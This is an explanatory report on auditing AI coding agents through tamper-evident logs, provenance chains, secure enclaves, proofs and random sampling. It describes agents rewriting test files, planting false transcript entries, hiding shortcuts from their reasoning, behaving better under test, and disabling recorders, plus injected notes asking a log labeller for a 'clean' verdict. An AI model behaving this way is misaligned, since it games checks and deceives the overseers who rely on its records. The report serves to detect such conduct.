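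Most audits fall into that last group, because the auditor and the auditee sign a contract and can name the log and the witnesses in it. A blockchain has bigger drawbacks than its cost, which in *Agent Flight Recorder* was $2.30 to anchor 100,000 events, with one root for every 100. The blockchain holds only the roots, so the developer must still keep the logs and hand them over. A developer could also post two histories under two identities, so the contract would still have to name the right identity. Brömme also points out that the order of entries on a blockchain can reflect fees and delays instead of the order in which things happened.

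### Runs that never reach the log

Now suppose that the developer's software deletes 400 of the 900 tampered runs as they finish, before the harness adds them to the log. The log then holds 59,600 runs with 500 cases of tampering, a rate of 0.84%. The entries are numbered from 1 to 59,600 without a gap. Every inclusion and consistency proof is valid and every witness signs, because nobody has altered, cut or forked the log.

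Consistency proofs show that nobody removed an entry after it entered the log, but not that the developer submitted every entry. Some proposals obscure this limit. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) lists "Merkle tree proofs" as the answer to missing records and sets the goal that auditors can "prove that they have received all records". Birkholz and colleagues, by contrast, warn that a party can register some of its statements and hold back others.

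Kamimura also recommends sequence numbers, which help if the numbering begins early enough. If the harness assigns a number only when it writes a finished run into the log, runs deleted before then leave no gap. The harness should instead request a number from the outside log before each run starts and file the result under that number afterwards. The 400 deleted runs would then leave 400 numbers with no result. Because the agreement counts an unexplained gap as tampering, the rate would return to 900 out of 60,000, or 1.5%. The developer could skip the request for some runs, but it would not yet know which ones would involve tampering, and leaving out runs at random does not change the expected rate. It could still cheat by doing runs in secret and requesting numbers only for those that turned out clean.

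Without periodic signed entries, Kamimura notes, an auditor cannot distinguish a period in which nothing happened from one whose records somebody deleted. The recorder could sign a short entry every minute giving the time, the latest run number and the number of runs in progress. This would add 43,200 entries in September, fewer than the number of runs. If someone switched the recorder off for an hour, 60 entries would be missing and the auditor could ask what ran in that time. But a working recorder would keep signing even if it received no data, so these entries cannot replace an outside record.

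According to Zhao, a claim that a log is complete can be supported only if the log has been compared with an outside record. The agent must not write that record, and every relevant action must appear in it. The auditor should compare the two in both directions, because a run on the computing provider's bill that is missing from the log is an omission, while a run in the log that is missing from the bill may have been invented.

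The comparison works best run by run. Suppose the provider bills only for total hours and an average run takes 12 minutes, so 60,000 runs use 12,000 hours. If the 400 deleted runs took 30 minutes each, they account for 200 hours, less than 2% of the total. Idle machines and failed starts could easily explain a difference of that size. If the bill identifies each container separately, the auditor can list the missing runs. A developer that owns its computers has no such bill, but the auditor could use records from customers' code repositories or from another company that supplies the model.

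An incomplete log can still refute a claim. Zhao notes that one authenticated violation contradicts a claim that every action met a policy, even if other records are missing, but that supporting the claim requires evidence that the log covers every action. The coding agent's developer claims a rate below 1%, so 600 authenticated cases in 60,000 runs would refute it, whatever the missing logs contain.

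Certificate Transparency partly avoids the problem because major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging, so an issuer has little to gain by leaving one out of the log. Similarly, a customer of the coding agent could have its code repository refuse any change that arrives without a receipt for the run. The developer could then hide a run only by withholding the work. This rule would not help with runs that deliver nothing, which may include many of the 10,000 that timed out.

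### Where to put the recorder

An AI agent that can run commands may be able to change its own log. If the harness keeps the log and the signing key in the same container as the agent, the agent could edit an entry and sign the new version. Agents in the Hugging Face case planted false entries in their own transcripts. The recorder therefore needs to run on a separate machine that the agent's actions must pass through, with credentials that the agent cannot use.

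A recorder is useful in two places. On the connection between the harness and the model, it can copy every request and reply, including tool calls that a harness such as SWE-agent rejects and fails to save. At the container's exits, such as its file store and network gateway, it can capture what each command did. In run 31,207, the first recorder would hold the agent's instruction to edit the test file, and the second would hold the new expected answer. A mismatch between them would point to a fault or a falsification.

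Log entries should record intention and result separately. Abak's format has separate records for a decision, the resulting instruction, the reported action and the observed effect. The instruction includes a hash of the authorised action and the execution record includes a hash of the action taken, so a verifier can check whether the two actions differ. If the log might need redacting later, each field should have its own secret random string, or salt.

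An agent with enough access might disable the recorder and then act. To prevent this, the gateway can hold each action until the recorder confirms that it has stored the request. But agents then stop working whenever the recorder does, which a developer may accept for edits to test files but not for every harmless command.

The developer may still have access to a recorder that the agent cannot reach. In Zhao's main example, the firm's own staff supply all three records of an agent's emails, which come from the agent, an authorisation server and a mail gateway. Comparing these records could expose an agent that sends an email without approval, but not a firm that edits all three exports to agree. To detect such edits, the recorder has to send its roots to an outsider as it records, and the auditor needs at least one record from another organisation.

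### Intact records of misleading reasoning

An exact record of what an agent wrote can still mislead an auditor, because the agent's written reasoning may omit what it is doing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning during training. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that scores well without doing the task.

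According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. That points to the penalty as the cause, though the evidence comes from one small run, which was not part of any production model, and one comparison.

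Similar training could make the invented developer's claim look true even if the log is complete and unaltered. Suppose the program that labels tampering relies on the agent's written reasoning, and the agent fails to mention 36.4% of its 900 cases. The program will find about 572, a rate of 0.95%, and the developer will report in good faith that the agent meets the 1% limit. If the agent had left out only 11.2% of the cases, the earlier figure, the program would have found about 799, a rate of 1.33%.

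The auditor should therefore identify tampering from changes to test files and treat the agent's reasoning as testimony. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves reasoning out of its records because it varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property problems. That seems too strict for an investigation, since reasoning can reveal a motive that actions alone do not. It is better to keep the reasoning and ask how the developer trained the model. Google's report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that the company avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors. But the accident shows that such a policy can fail without anyone intending it. The inventory of evidence should therefore include the rewards and penalties that could depend on the model's reasoning, and the dates when they applied.

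### What the recent proposals have tested

*Agent Flight Recorder* has some of the most concrete measurements among recent designs for AI audit logs. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the Vienna University of Economics and Business built a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code and tested it on simulated agent activity and real SWE-agent logs. In these tests, the prototype detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms. The mathematics already guarantees most of this detection to anyone who holds the right root, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed.

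The overhead measurements are more informative. The full system added a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. If each of the 60,000 runs contained 100 events, the month's total would be about five minutes of computing and three gigabytes of storage. A developer could hardly cite that overhead as a reason not to keep such a log, though a recorder that makes each action wait for a reply from an outside machine would slow the agent more.

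There is less evidence that the other designs work. Abak, an independent researcher, tested AIREP mostly with software and examples from the project itself. Outsiders built one program that produces AIREP records and another that checks them, but for different versions of AIREP, so nobody has shown that the two work together. Brömme states that *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* includes no empirical evaluation. Zhao proved several results about what evidence can support, but constructed the email records for teaching and did not run an agent.

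Commercial interest is another reason to weigh these sources differently. Kao works for Codebat Technologies, a company that draws on its own experience with regulated AI systems. Readers can check the paper's proofs, but its claim that the added overhead is "small and predictable" rests on the company's own measurements of a prototype. Kamimura writes for the VeritasChain Standards Organization. The proposal appears on the IETF's website, but only as a draft, which anyone may submit and which expires after six months. RFC 9943, by contrast, went through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community, though that consensus concerns the design and not its performance in an AI audit.

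In a harder test, one team would run a developer's logging system and drop or falsify whatever it liked. A second team, with only the outside roots and the provider's bills, would try to work out what was missing. This would cover omissions as well as edits, and would show how often accidental faults look deliberate.

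## Proving where evidence came from and which model was tested

An unaltered log can still describe the wrong model. The September logs might come from a more cautious version of the coding agent than the one customers use, and every hash in them would still verify. The auditor needs to know who produced each piece of evidence, who handled it afterwards and which software was running at the time. Financial auditors have detailed rules about sources and intermediaries. An AI auditor can identify the software using signed records of each step, special hardware and, for small models, mathematical proofs.

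### Why auditors write to the bank themselves

The PCAOB ranks evidence by its source. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained through others, and an original is better than a copy. Answers from the company's staff are never enough on their own.

A document from an outside source is weaker evidence if the company being audited delivers it. When the company provides such a document electronically, a new rule requires the auditor to learn how the company obtained and stored it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, and the PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement to help auditors follow it.

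Under PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), auditors checking cash held by a bank or other third party should either ask the holder to confirm the balance or look it up themselves in the holder's records. The auditor chooses what to confirm, and sends the request and receives the reply without going through the company.

Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 over a missing €1.9 billion, shows why auditors need to establish where evidence came from. *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (Kahn, 2020) draws on a Financial Times report with anonymous sources. According to that report, Ernst & Young (EY) checked Wirecard's money at a Singapore bank from 2016 to 2018 using screenshots and documents from Wirecard and a trustee. The bank later said that neither had ever held an escrow account there. Wirecard said in 2019 that the money had moved to the Philippines, and EY also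 saw statements from two banks there. The banks eventually told EY that the statements were spurious, and Fortune (2020) reported that both denied having Wirecard as a client.

A direct enquiry to the bank in Singapore would probably have exposed the problem years earlier, though EY blamed an elaborate fraud that even the most robust audit might have missed. Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018 and took action against the firm and five auditors. The criminal case is still open, and Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the verdict date for Markus Braun, the former chief executive, and two other defendants. Braun says that the business was real and that others stole the profits. The presiding judge said in September that the court had found no sign that this business existed, according to finanzen.at's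 *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

A bank confirmation is useful evidence only if the auditor's request reaches the bank. Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, gave its auditors an address for confirmation requests that belonged to one of its own lawyers. Brian Fox, a former accountant who founded a company that sells electronic confirmations, told Kahn that he had never checked an address in his years as an auditor. Fox has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the PCAOB also lists a reply from an unexpected address among the signs that someone may have intercepted a request.

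In the invented case, the computing provider corresponds to the bank. The auditor should find the provider's contact details independently and ask how many containers the developer started in September. This is better than asking whether 50,000 is the right number, because a busy clerk could agree without checking. The PCAOB calls an open question like this a blank form, and notes that it may give more reliable evidence but fewer replies. The question should cover all the developer's accounts, since the developer could have run awkward jobs under a second one. The auditor should also ask whether the provider owns part of the developer or depends on it for much of its income.

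### A ranking for AI evidence

The same principles give a rough ranking for the evidence about the coding agent, from most to least reliable:

| Evidence | What could still be wrong with it |
|---|---|
| New runs that the auditor carries out on an identified model, using machines the developer does not control | The agent may behave differently in a test |
| Records that come straight from the computing provider or from customers | The source may know that a run took place but not what the agent did |
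| Signed results from a secure enclave on neutral premises, with software the auditor has checked | The hardware or software may have flaws |
| The developer's logs, with hashes lodged outside as the runs took place | Entries may have been false from the start, and some runs may never have reached the log |
| A provider's bill that the developer forwards | The developer may have edited it |
| The developer's logs, with no outside hashes | The developer may have changed anything |
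| The developer's summary, staff statements and the agent's own account | The writer may be mistaken or have a motive to mislead |

The best source of evidence can change with the question. The provider is an excellent source on whether there were 50,000 runs or 60,000, but it cannot tell whether the agent rewrote a test in run 31,207. The PCAOB favours outside sources that are knowledgeable as well as independent, and few outsiders know much about what an AI agent did. New runs show how the agent behaves now, but only indirectly how it behaved in September. Most auditors will therefore also need the developer's own records and a way to trace them to a particular model.

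### A signed chain from training to report

Provenance is a record of where a piece of evidence came from and each step it passed through. Software engineers can record it with a framework called in-toto, which uses two kinds of signed file. In a *layout*, the person responsible for the whole process lists the steps, who may carry out each one and which outputs must feed into later steps. Whoever carries out a step then signs a *link*, which contains the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. The auditor checks the signatures against the layout and compares the hashes from one step to the next.

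Two other tools, model signing and PROV, fill in parts of this chain. A large model occupies many files, so a model-signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a shared vocabulary for entities (such as a model), activities (such as a test) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible), and connects them with relations such as "used" and "was generated by". PROV makes a chain easier to read but does not protect it, because it does not include signatures.

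A chain for the September runs might look like this, with each hash shortened to four characters. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

| Step | What went in | What came out | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data 19d0, training code c47e | Checkpoint 8f2a | Training team |
| Release | Checkpoint 8f2a, compression settings 70b5 | Released model 3c90 | Release team |
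| Test | Model 3c90, harness 51b7, tasks e6d4 | 60,000 logs with root a917 | Recorder |
| Labelling | Logs a917, labelling program 0b3f | Labels 62cc | Evaluation team |
| Report | Labels 62cc | Tampering rate of 1.5% | A named manager |

Suppose the developer tests a more cautious version of the agent instead. The link for the test records the model's hash as 3d11, which no earlier step produced, so the chain breaks between release and test. If, before labelling begins, an engineer drops the 10,000 runs that timed out, the link for labelling starts from logs with the root b204, although the test produced a917. The auditor can ask what happened in between and will learn about the time limit. The developer has to explain any break, but a break does not prove misconduct, since a harmless rebuild of the model also changes its hash.

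The main weakness is that a link contains only what its signer chose to state. Staff could run model 3d11 and sign a link that names 3c90. If the developer holds every key, it can produce a false chain with no breaks. The auditor can make this harder by keeping the layout, placing the recorder's key beyond the developer's reach and computing some of the hashes personally. None of this helps much when the auditor reaches the model over the internet, because the auditor receives only the model's name and its answers. Besides the weights, the chain needs hashes of the developer's instructions, the time limits and any filters around the model, because these also affect the agent's behaviour.

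Steps that clean up their input need particular care because they can remove evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. An applicant might hide instructions to the model in white text or in a file's metadata. Bicakci's design strips out such material but keeps a hash of the original, a hash of the cleaned version and a report of anything suspicious. An auditor of the coding agent faces a similar risk if a language model labels the logs, because the agent wrote some of the text in them and could include a note asking for a verdict of "clean". By comparing the original and cleaned logs, the auditor can tell whether the cleaning removed that note or removed evidence of tampering.

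### Running a test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave lets an auditor check what software ran without relying on an employee's word. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that isolates a computation, even from the machine's owner, and can sign a statement about the software it is running. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

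When the enclave starts up at the beginning of a test, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the lowest-level code up to the program that will run the test. The enclave also creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip then signs an attestation report containing the hashes, called measurements, and the new public key.

Before sending anything secret, the auditor and the developer each check the report. The auditor supplies a random number that has to appear in it, which stops the developer from replaying an old report. They both check the chip maker's signature and compare the measurements with the values they expect. A measurement is only a string of characters, so they also need to know which software it stands for. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it and check whether the hash matches. The source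 code for the lowest layers is closed, so everyone has to trust the chip maker for those.

The developer then encrypts the model with the enclave's public key, and the auditor does the same with the test prompts and the program that scores the answers. Only the enclave can decrypt them. The chip encrypts everything in its memory with a key that it destroys when the enclave stops. After the test, the enclave signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the prompts and the scoring program. Anyone can check this statement months later against the model hash the developer registered before the test.

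Each side may want to keep its code secret as well as its data. The auditor would then be trusting the prompts to unknown code that might copy them out. Trask and colleagues propose breaking the code down into elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that give away no trade secrets. The developer can hide which operations it uses and in what order, as long as a program confirms that they all come from an approved list of operations that cannot send data out.

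Measuring the code at start-up cannot detect later changes. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tried to change its own test harness, because the hash would no longer match. But they also point out that an administrator who could log in after the measurement could change the code without affecting the hash the enclave had already signed. A coding agent that gained access to the harness could do the same, so the harness has to keep the agent in a separate sandbox within the enclave. The agent's files and tools should also be inside the enclave, or the developer could feed the agent false results from outside.

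In 2025, researchers published attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine defeat its enclave attestation, so a developer that owns the machine might be able to forge a report for a test that never ran. The auditor should therefore ask for a machine in a data centre that the developer neither owns nor runs.

### What a prototype cost

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version at the University of Cambridge. The enclave gives out only one overall result, along with its signed statement, and publishes both in a transparency log. They tested Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation, using 500 prompts for each. Their enclaves, from Amazon's cloud service, could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models. They therefore used ordinary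 processors and a compressed copy of the model, and compared the enclave with three unprotected setups:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores, compressed model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
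| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without it, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 for this comparison, but that is the ratio between the cost of the unprotected cores and the GPU. The protection reduced speed by only about a tenth, so nearly all the slowness came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

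At these speeds, a coding run that used 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. All 60,000 runs would cost $348,000 in the enclave, compared with $7,200 on the GPU. A fresh batch of 1,200 runs in the enclave would cost about $7,000, which is little for an audit. The cost would be higher for a leading coding agent, which uses a far larger model.

The enclave can compress the model itself and sign a statement that the compressed copy came from the original, which gives the auditor an unbroken chain between them. Schnabl and colleagues say this lets a developer convince others that testing the compressed copy is a valid approximation of testing the original. However, the chain shows only where the copy came from, not that it behaves like the original. In Schnabl and colleagues' results, the compressed copy scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general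 knowledge than the full model did on the GPU, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. An auditor should therefore compare the two models on a public test before applying results from one to the other.

The prototype also relies on Amazon, which makes the enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but increases the risk of a leak, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model or the prompts.

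### The double-blind test of a Google model

Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 that outsiders had used an enclave to test one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In this kind of double-blind evaluation, the company does not see the test prompts and the evaluator does not see the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares hiding the prompts to keeping exam questions from a student. If an evaluator sends prompts to a company in the usual way, the prompts can end up in the training data for its next model and inflate that model's score.

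Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had already tried the idea on a small scale in 2024, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Unlike in 2026, neither side had secrets to protect, because the trial used only GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, ran the first test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran the second test with its own prompts about harmful content in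 Singapore. Both tests ran on Google's cloud service, on a machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, collected the two sides' code and data and ran the code only after both sides had approved it.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and did not measure it in the pilot. Even if the true overhead were several times higher, it would still be far below the Cambridge prototype's. The larger burden was people's time, because lawyers had to draw up agreements and engineers had to review code. The pilot also ran the model on a single GPU, whereas the largest models need many, and the team has not yet extended the method to a cluster.

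The technical report describes three limits. First, the software that runs Gemini includes proprietary operations that would have taken too much work to replace with open ones, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts or check it against an approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Second, the operating system's source code is open and outsiders have validated its build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce the finished file exactly because the process uses Google's private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

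Together these limits weaken the claim by Isaac and colleagues that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy because the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat it. That argument is strongest when the cloud provider is a neutral third party. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the machine and verified the report. Nothing suggests Google looked at the prompts, but the evaluators relied partly on its word.

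Under PCAOB rules, an auditor may use an intermediary to exchange confirmations with a bank only if the company under audit cannot override the intermediary's safeguards. By the same standard, an auditor should not treat an attestation that passed through Google's services as independent confirmation of a claim about a Google model. It would help if the evaluators used their own software to verify the chip makers' signatures, as the paper's general design already recommends, and if the test ran on another company's cloud.

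The pilot mainly protected secrets, and an audit of the coding agent would need more. To keep the developer from submitting a specially prepared model, the enclave has to hash the weights as well as the software, as the Cambridge prototype did. Trask and colleagues also note that whichever side launches the enclave can turn it off. If the developer launched it and could see results during the test, it could stop a test that was going badly and start again. To prevent this, the auditor can launch the enclave instead, or require a registered number for every start and count an unfinished test as a failure.

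### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its private inputs, and it does not depend on a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment c to the model's weights w. It then runs the model on an input x and publishes the output y with a proof of this statement:

*I know w and r such that c = H(r || w), and the model with weights w turns x into y.*

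As in any commitment, r is a secret random string. The verifier learns that the statement is true but nothing else about w or r.

In one common design, the developer's software turns the model's calculation into a long list of additions and multiplications, and encodes all the intermediate values in polynomials. Two of these polynomials are identical if every step was done correctly, and different otherwise. The developer commits to the polynomials, and the verifier then compares their values at a random point instead of repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. If d is about a billion (2^30) and there are 2^128 points to choose from, an incorrect calculation passes with a probability of at most 2^−98.

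Such a proof would stop the coding agent's developer from testing one model and naming another, provided the developer had committed to the weights beforehand. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the developer could still generate twenty replies and prove only the best one, unless the auditor supplies the random numbers. The proof also covers only what the model wrote. To show that the agent changed a test file in run 31,207, the auditor would still need a record from the container, or a much larger proof that included the container's software.

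ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early system of this kind. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. The developer can then use further proofs to answer an auditor's questions, such as whether the data included a copyrighted work. The demonstrations used image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are far smaller than the models behind coding agents.

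This method is still too expensive for large models. Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that producing proofs remained computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights, and called the technique a medium-to-long-term alternative to enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues described proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower. Neither source gives a price, but a rough estimate is possible. The 60,000 runs took 12,000 hours, which would cost about $11,000 at the 89 cents an hour that the Cambridge team paid to rent its GPU. If proving each run took a thousand times as much computing, the total would be about $11 million, and a large model would need many such GPUs at once.

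Proofs take far less computation when the calculation is simple. Suppose the developer has committed to a label for each of the 60,000 runs, and customers' contracts forbid it from publishing individual labels. It could still prove that exactly 900 of the committed labels are "tampered", since this involves little more than counting, but the proof would not show that the labels were correct.

### Weak tests and models that change after the audit

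None of these methods shows that a test was good. Bicakci makes the same point about grant proposals, where attestation can show that the agency used the right model and scoring rules but not that the score was fair. A developer could run 1,200 easy tasks in the enclave that the coding agent has no reason to cheat on. The agent would tamper with nothing, the chip would sign the result and every hash would match the register. The agent might also recognise that it was in a test and behave better than it does in normal use. Someone experienced with such agents has to judge whether the tasks are hard and realistic enough to reveal tampering.

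An attested test also doesn't show, by itself, that customers get the model that passed. As a partial solution, Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave too. That enclave fetches the published audit result and starts only if the model's hash matches. Each reply then comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and its audit result. This works only for customers whose requests go to such an enclave and who check the statements, either themselves or with software. The developer could still serve everyone else from ordinary machines. If it replaced the model on those machines on 1 October, the signed result from September would still be valid, but it would describe a model that those customers no longer used.

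## Letting the auditor choose what to examine

Even when the auditor knows that the September logs are intact and describe the right model, the developer can show only clean ones if it decides which logs the auditor reads. If the auditor instead picks at random from a record that the developer can no longer change, a few hundred logs can be enough to test a claim about all 50,000. An auditor can also send new questions to a live system, but then the developer sees the questions before the system answers them.

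### Commit, draw, then name the sample

A random sample is convincing only if three steps happen in a fixed order. First, the developer commits to the whole record by giving the auditor the root of a Merkle tree that covers every log, the number of runs, and its own label for each run, "tampered" or "clean". Second, someone draws a random number that the developer could not have predicted. Third, a public formula turns that number into a list of runs, and the developer hands over the logs of those runs with inclusion proofs, which show that the logs belong to the committed record. Under the agreement, a log that the developer cannot produce counts as tampered.

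Now suppose the draw comes before the commitment. The formula is public, so the developer can work out which 300 of its 50,000 runs the auditor will read. At a tampering rate of 1.5%, only four or five of those are likely to have been tampered with. The developer can doctor those few logs, commit to the result and pass. If it had to commit first, it would have to relabel 251 runs and hope that the auditor opened none of them.

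If the auditor names the sample before the random number is drawn, the number cannot affect the choice. The auditor has chosen by habit or judgement, perhaps taking the first run of every hour, and a developer that knows the habit can prepare for it. Even if nobody cheats, the auditor cannot calculate how likely such a sample was to miss a problem. The worst order is for the auditor to name the sample before the developer commits to its logs, because the developer can then rewrite exactly the logs the auditor asked for and commit to the rewritten versions.

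The random number must not come from the developer, even indirectly. The Merkle root looks random but is unsuitable, because the developer can change a harmless detail in one log to get a new root and therefore a new sample. At a tampering rate of 1.5%, about one in 90 samples of 300 runs contains no tampered run, so the developer could 
soon find a root that gives such a sample. Rolling dice in public avoids this. Alternatively, the auditor and the developer can each commit to a secret random number, reveal both and hash them together. The developer should reveal its number first, because whoever goes second learns the sample early and could refuse to continue.

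### How many runs to read

If a share p of the runs is tampered, the chance that n random logs include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the 50,000 runs, this gives:

| Share of runs tampered | Tampered runs in the log | Chance that 300 logs include one | Logs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 750 | 99% | 200 |
| 1% | 500 | 95% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 78% | 600 |
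| 0.1% | 50 | 26% | 3,000 |

A developer might claim that fewer than 1% of its 50,000 runs were tampered with. If that is false, at least 500 runs were tampered with, and a random sample of 300 logs would include one or more of them at least 95% of the time. Finding none therefore supports the claim. It would not support a claim of less than 0.1%, because if 50 runs were tampered with, the sample would miss all of them about three times in four. As a rule of thumb, an auditor needs 3/p logs to test a claim that the tampering rate is below p, so testing the 0.1% claim takes 3,000 logs. At ten minutes each, 300 logs take 50 hours to read and 3,000 take 500 hours.

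These figures hold only if the reader recognises tampering in every altered log. A reader who misses one case in five needs to read about 375 logs instead of 300.

A test that allows no tampered runs can also fail an honest developer. If the true rate is 0.6%, the claim is true, but a sample of 300 logs will contain no tampered runs only 16% of the time. With a larger sample of 3,000 logs, the auditor could accept up to 20 tampered runs. A developer with a true rate of 1% would then pass less than 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.6% would pass about 73% of the time. The register entry should fix both the sample size and the pass mark.

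### Looking for rare and severe events

Random sampling works poorly for serious but very rare events. Suppose that in five of the 50,000 runs the agent copied a customer's passwords to an outside server. A random sample of 3,000 has only a 27% chance of including any of the five, and the auditor would have to read about 22,500 logs to raise that to 95%.

The auditor should therefore also search the full record for warning signs, such as connections to unfamiliar addresses, unusually long runs, or runs that customers complained about. If 400 runs connected to an unfamiliar address, and four of the five thefts are among them, reading those 400 logs takes about 67 hours and finds all four. The developer should not learn the search terms before it commits to the logs.

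A search finds only what the auditor thought to look for. OpenAI's first keyword search, for example, missed most of the attack on Hugging Face. The auditor can estimate what a search misses by reading a random sample of the runs it left out. The audit report should present the search results and the sample results separately, because suspicious runs are not typical of the rest.

### How election officials do it

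US election officials have a well-developed version of this method, the risk-limiting audit. People examine a random sample of paper ballots to check whether the machines named the right winner. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires counties to submit their records before the ballots to be audited are selected. On the tenth day after the election, each county with suitable machines exports a file of cast vote records, which show how the machines read every ballot card. The county must also keep, independently of the voting system, a manifest listing where each batch of ballot cards is stored. It checks that the two files contain the same number of cards, hashes both and uploads them to the state. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling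 a ten-sided die until they have a number of at least 20 digits, which software uses to select the ballots.

Two people from different parties then fetch each ballot, or watch staff do so, and check the seals on its container. The audit board reads the voter's marks, and the state compares its reading with the machine's record. Normally, county clerk staff and people who settled unclear ballots during the count may not serve on the board. If the sample does not meet the risk limit, the state draws more ballots, and this can continue up to a full hand count.

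The Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2024) covers the November 2024 election. The manifest and the vote records both listed 458,224 ballot cards, and the risk limit was 3%. The audit boards examined 131 cards. They found no discrepancies in the three contests under audit and one discrepancy in another contest.

A sample of 131 cards could be enough because the winner of the race for county clerk led by 32,770 votes. Misreading one card can change the lead by at most two votes, so the machines would have had to misread at least 16,385 cards, or 3.6% of the total, to name the wrong winner. The chance that a random sample of 131 would include none of those cards is less than 1%.

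Other states use variations. In November 2026, ten state employees rolled dice on a livestream for Pennsylvania's audit of the governor's race, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Pennsylvania's counties hand-count whole batches instead of single ballots. Texas also rolled dice on a livestream that month to begin its first legally required statewide audit, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). A livestream lets anyone watch the draw, but Colorado's practice of handing the die to members of the public requires less trust.

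Hand counts rarely match machine counts perfectly. In Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024), 381 of 442 batches matched exactly, and the rest fell within the expected margin of error. An AI auditor should likewise agree in advance how many small disagreements are acceptable. Two people should label each run separately, using a written guide to what counts as tampering.

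### Checking the developer's labels

The coding agent's auditor can read far fewer logs by checking the developer's labels against them, much as Colorado compares its vote records with the paper ballots. Suppose the developer's committed labels mark 400 of the 50,000 runs as tampered. The claim allows fewer than 500, so it is false only if at least 100 tampered runs are labeled "clean". A random sample of 1,500 logs would include at least one of 100 such runs 95% of the time. If the auditor finds none, the sample supports the claim. If the auditor finds one, they have to enlarge the sample, as Colorado does. An auditor who ignored the labels would have to read more than 10,000 logs for an 80% chance of confirming a true rate of 0.8%.

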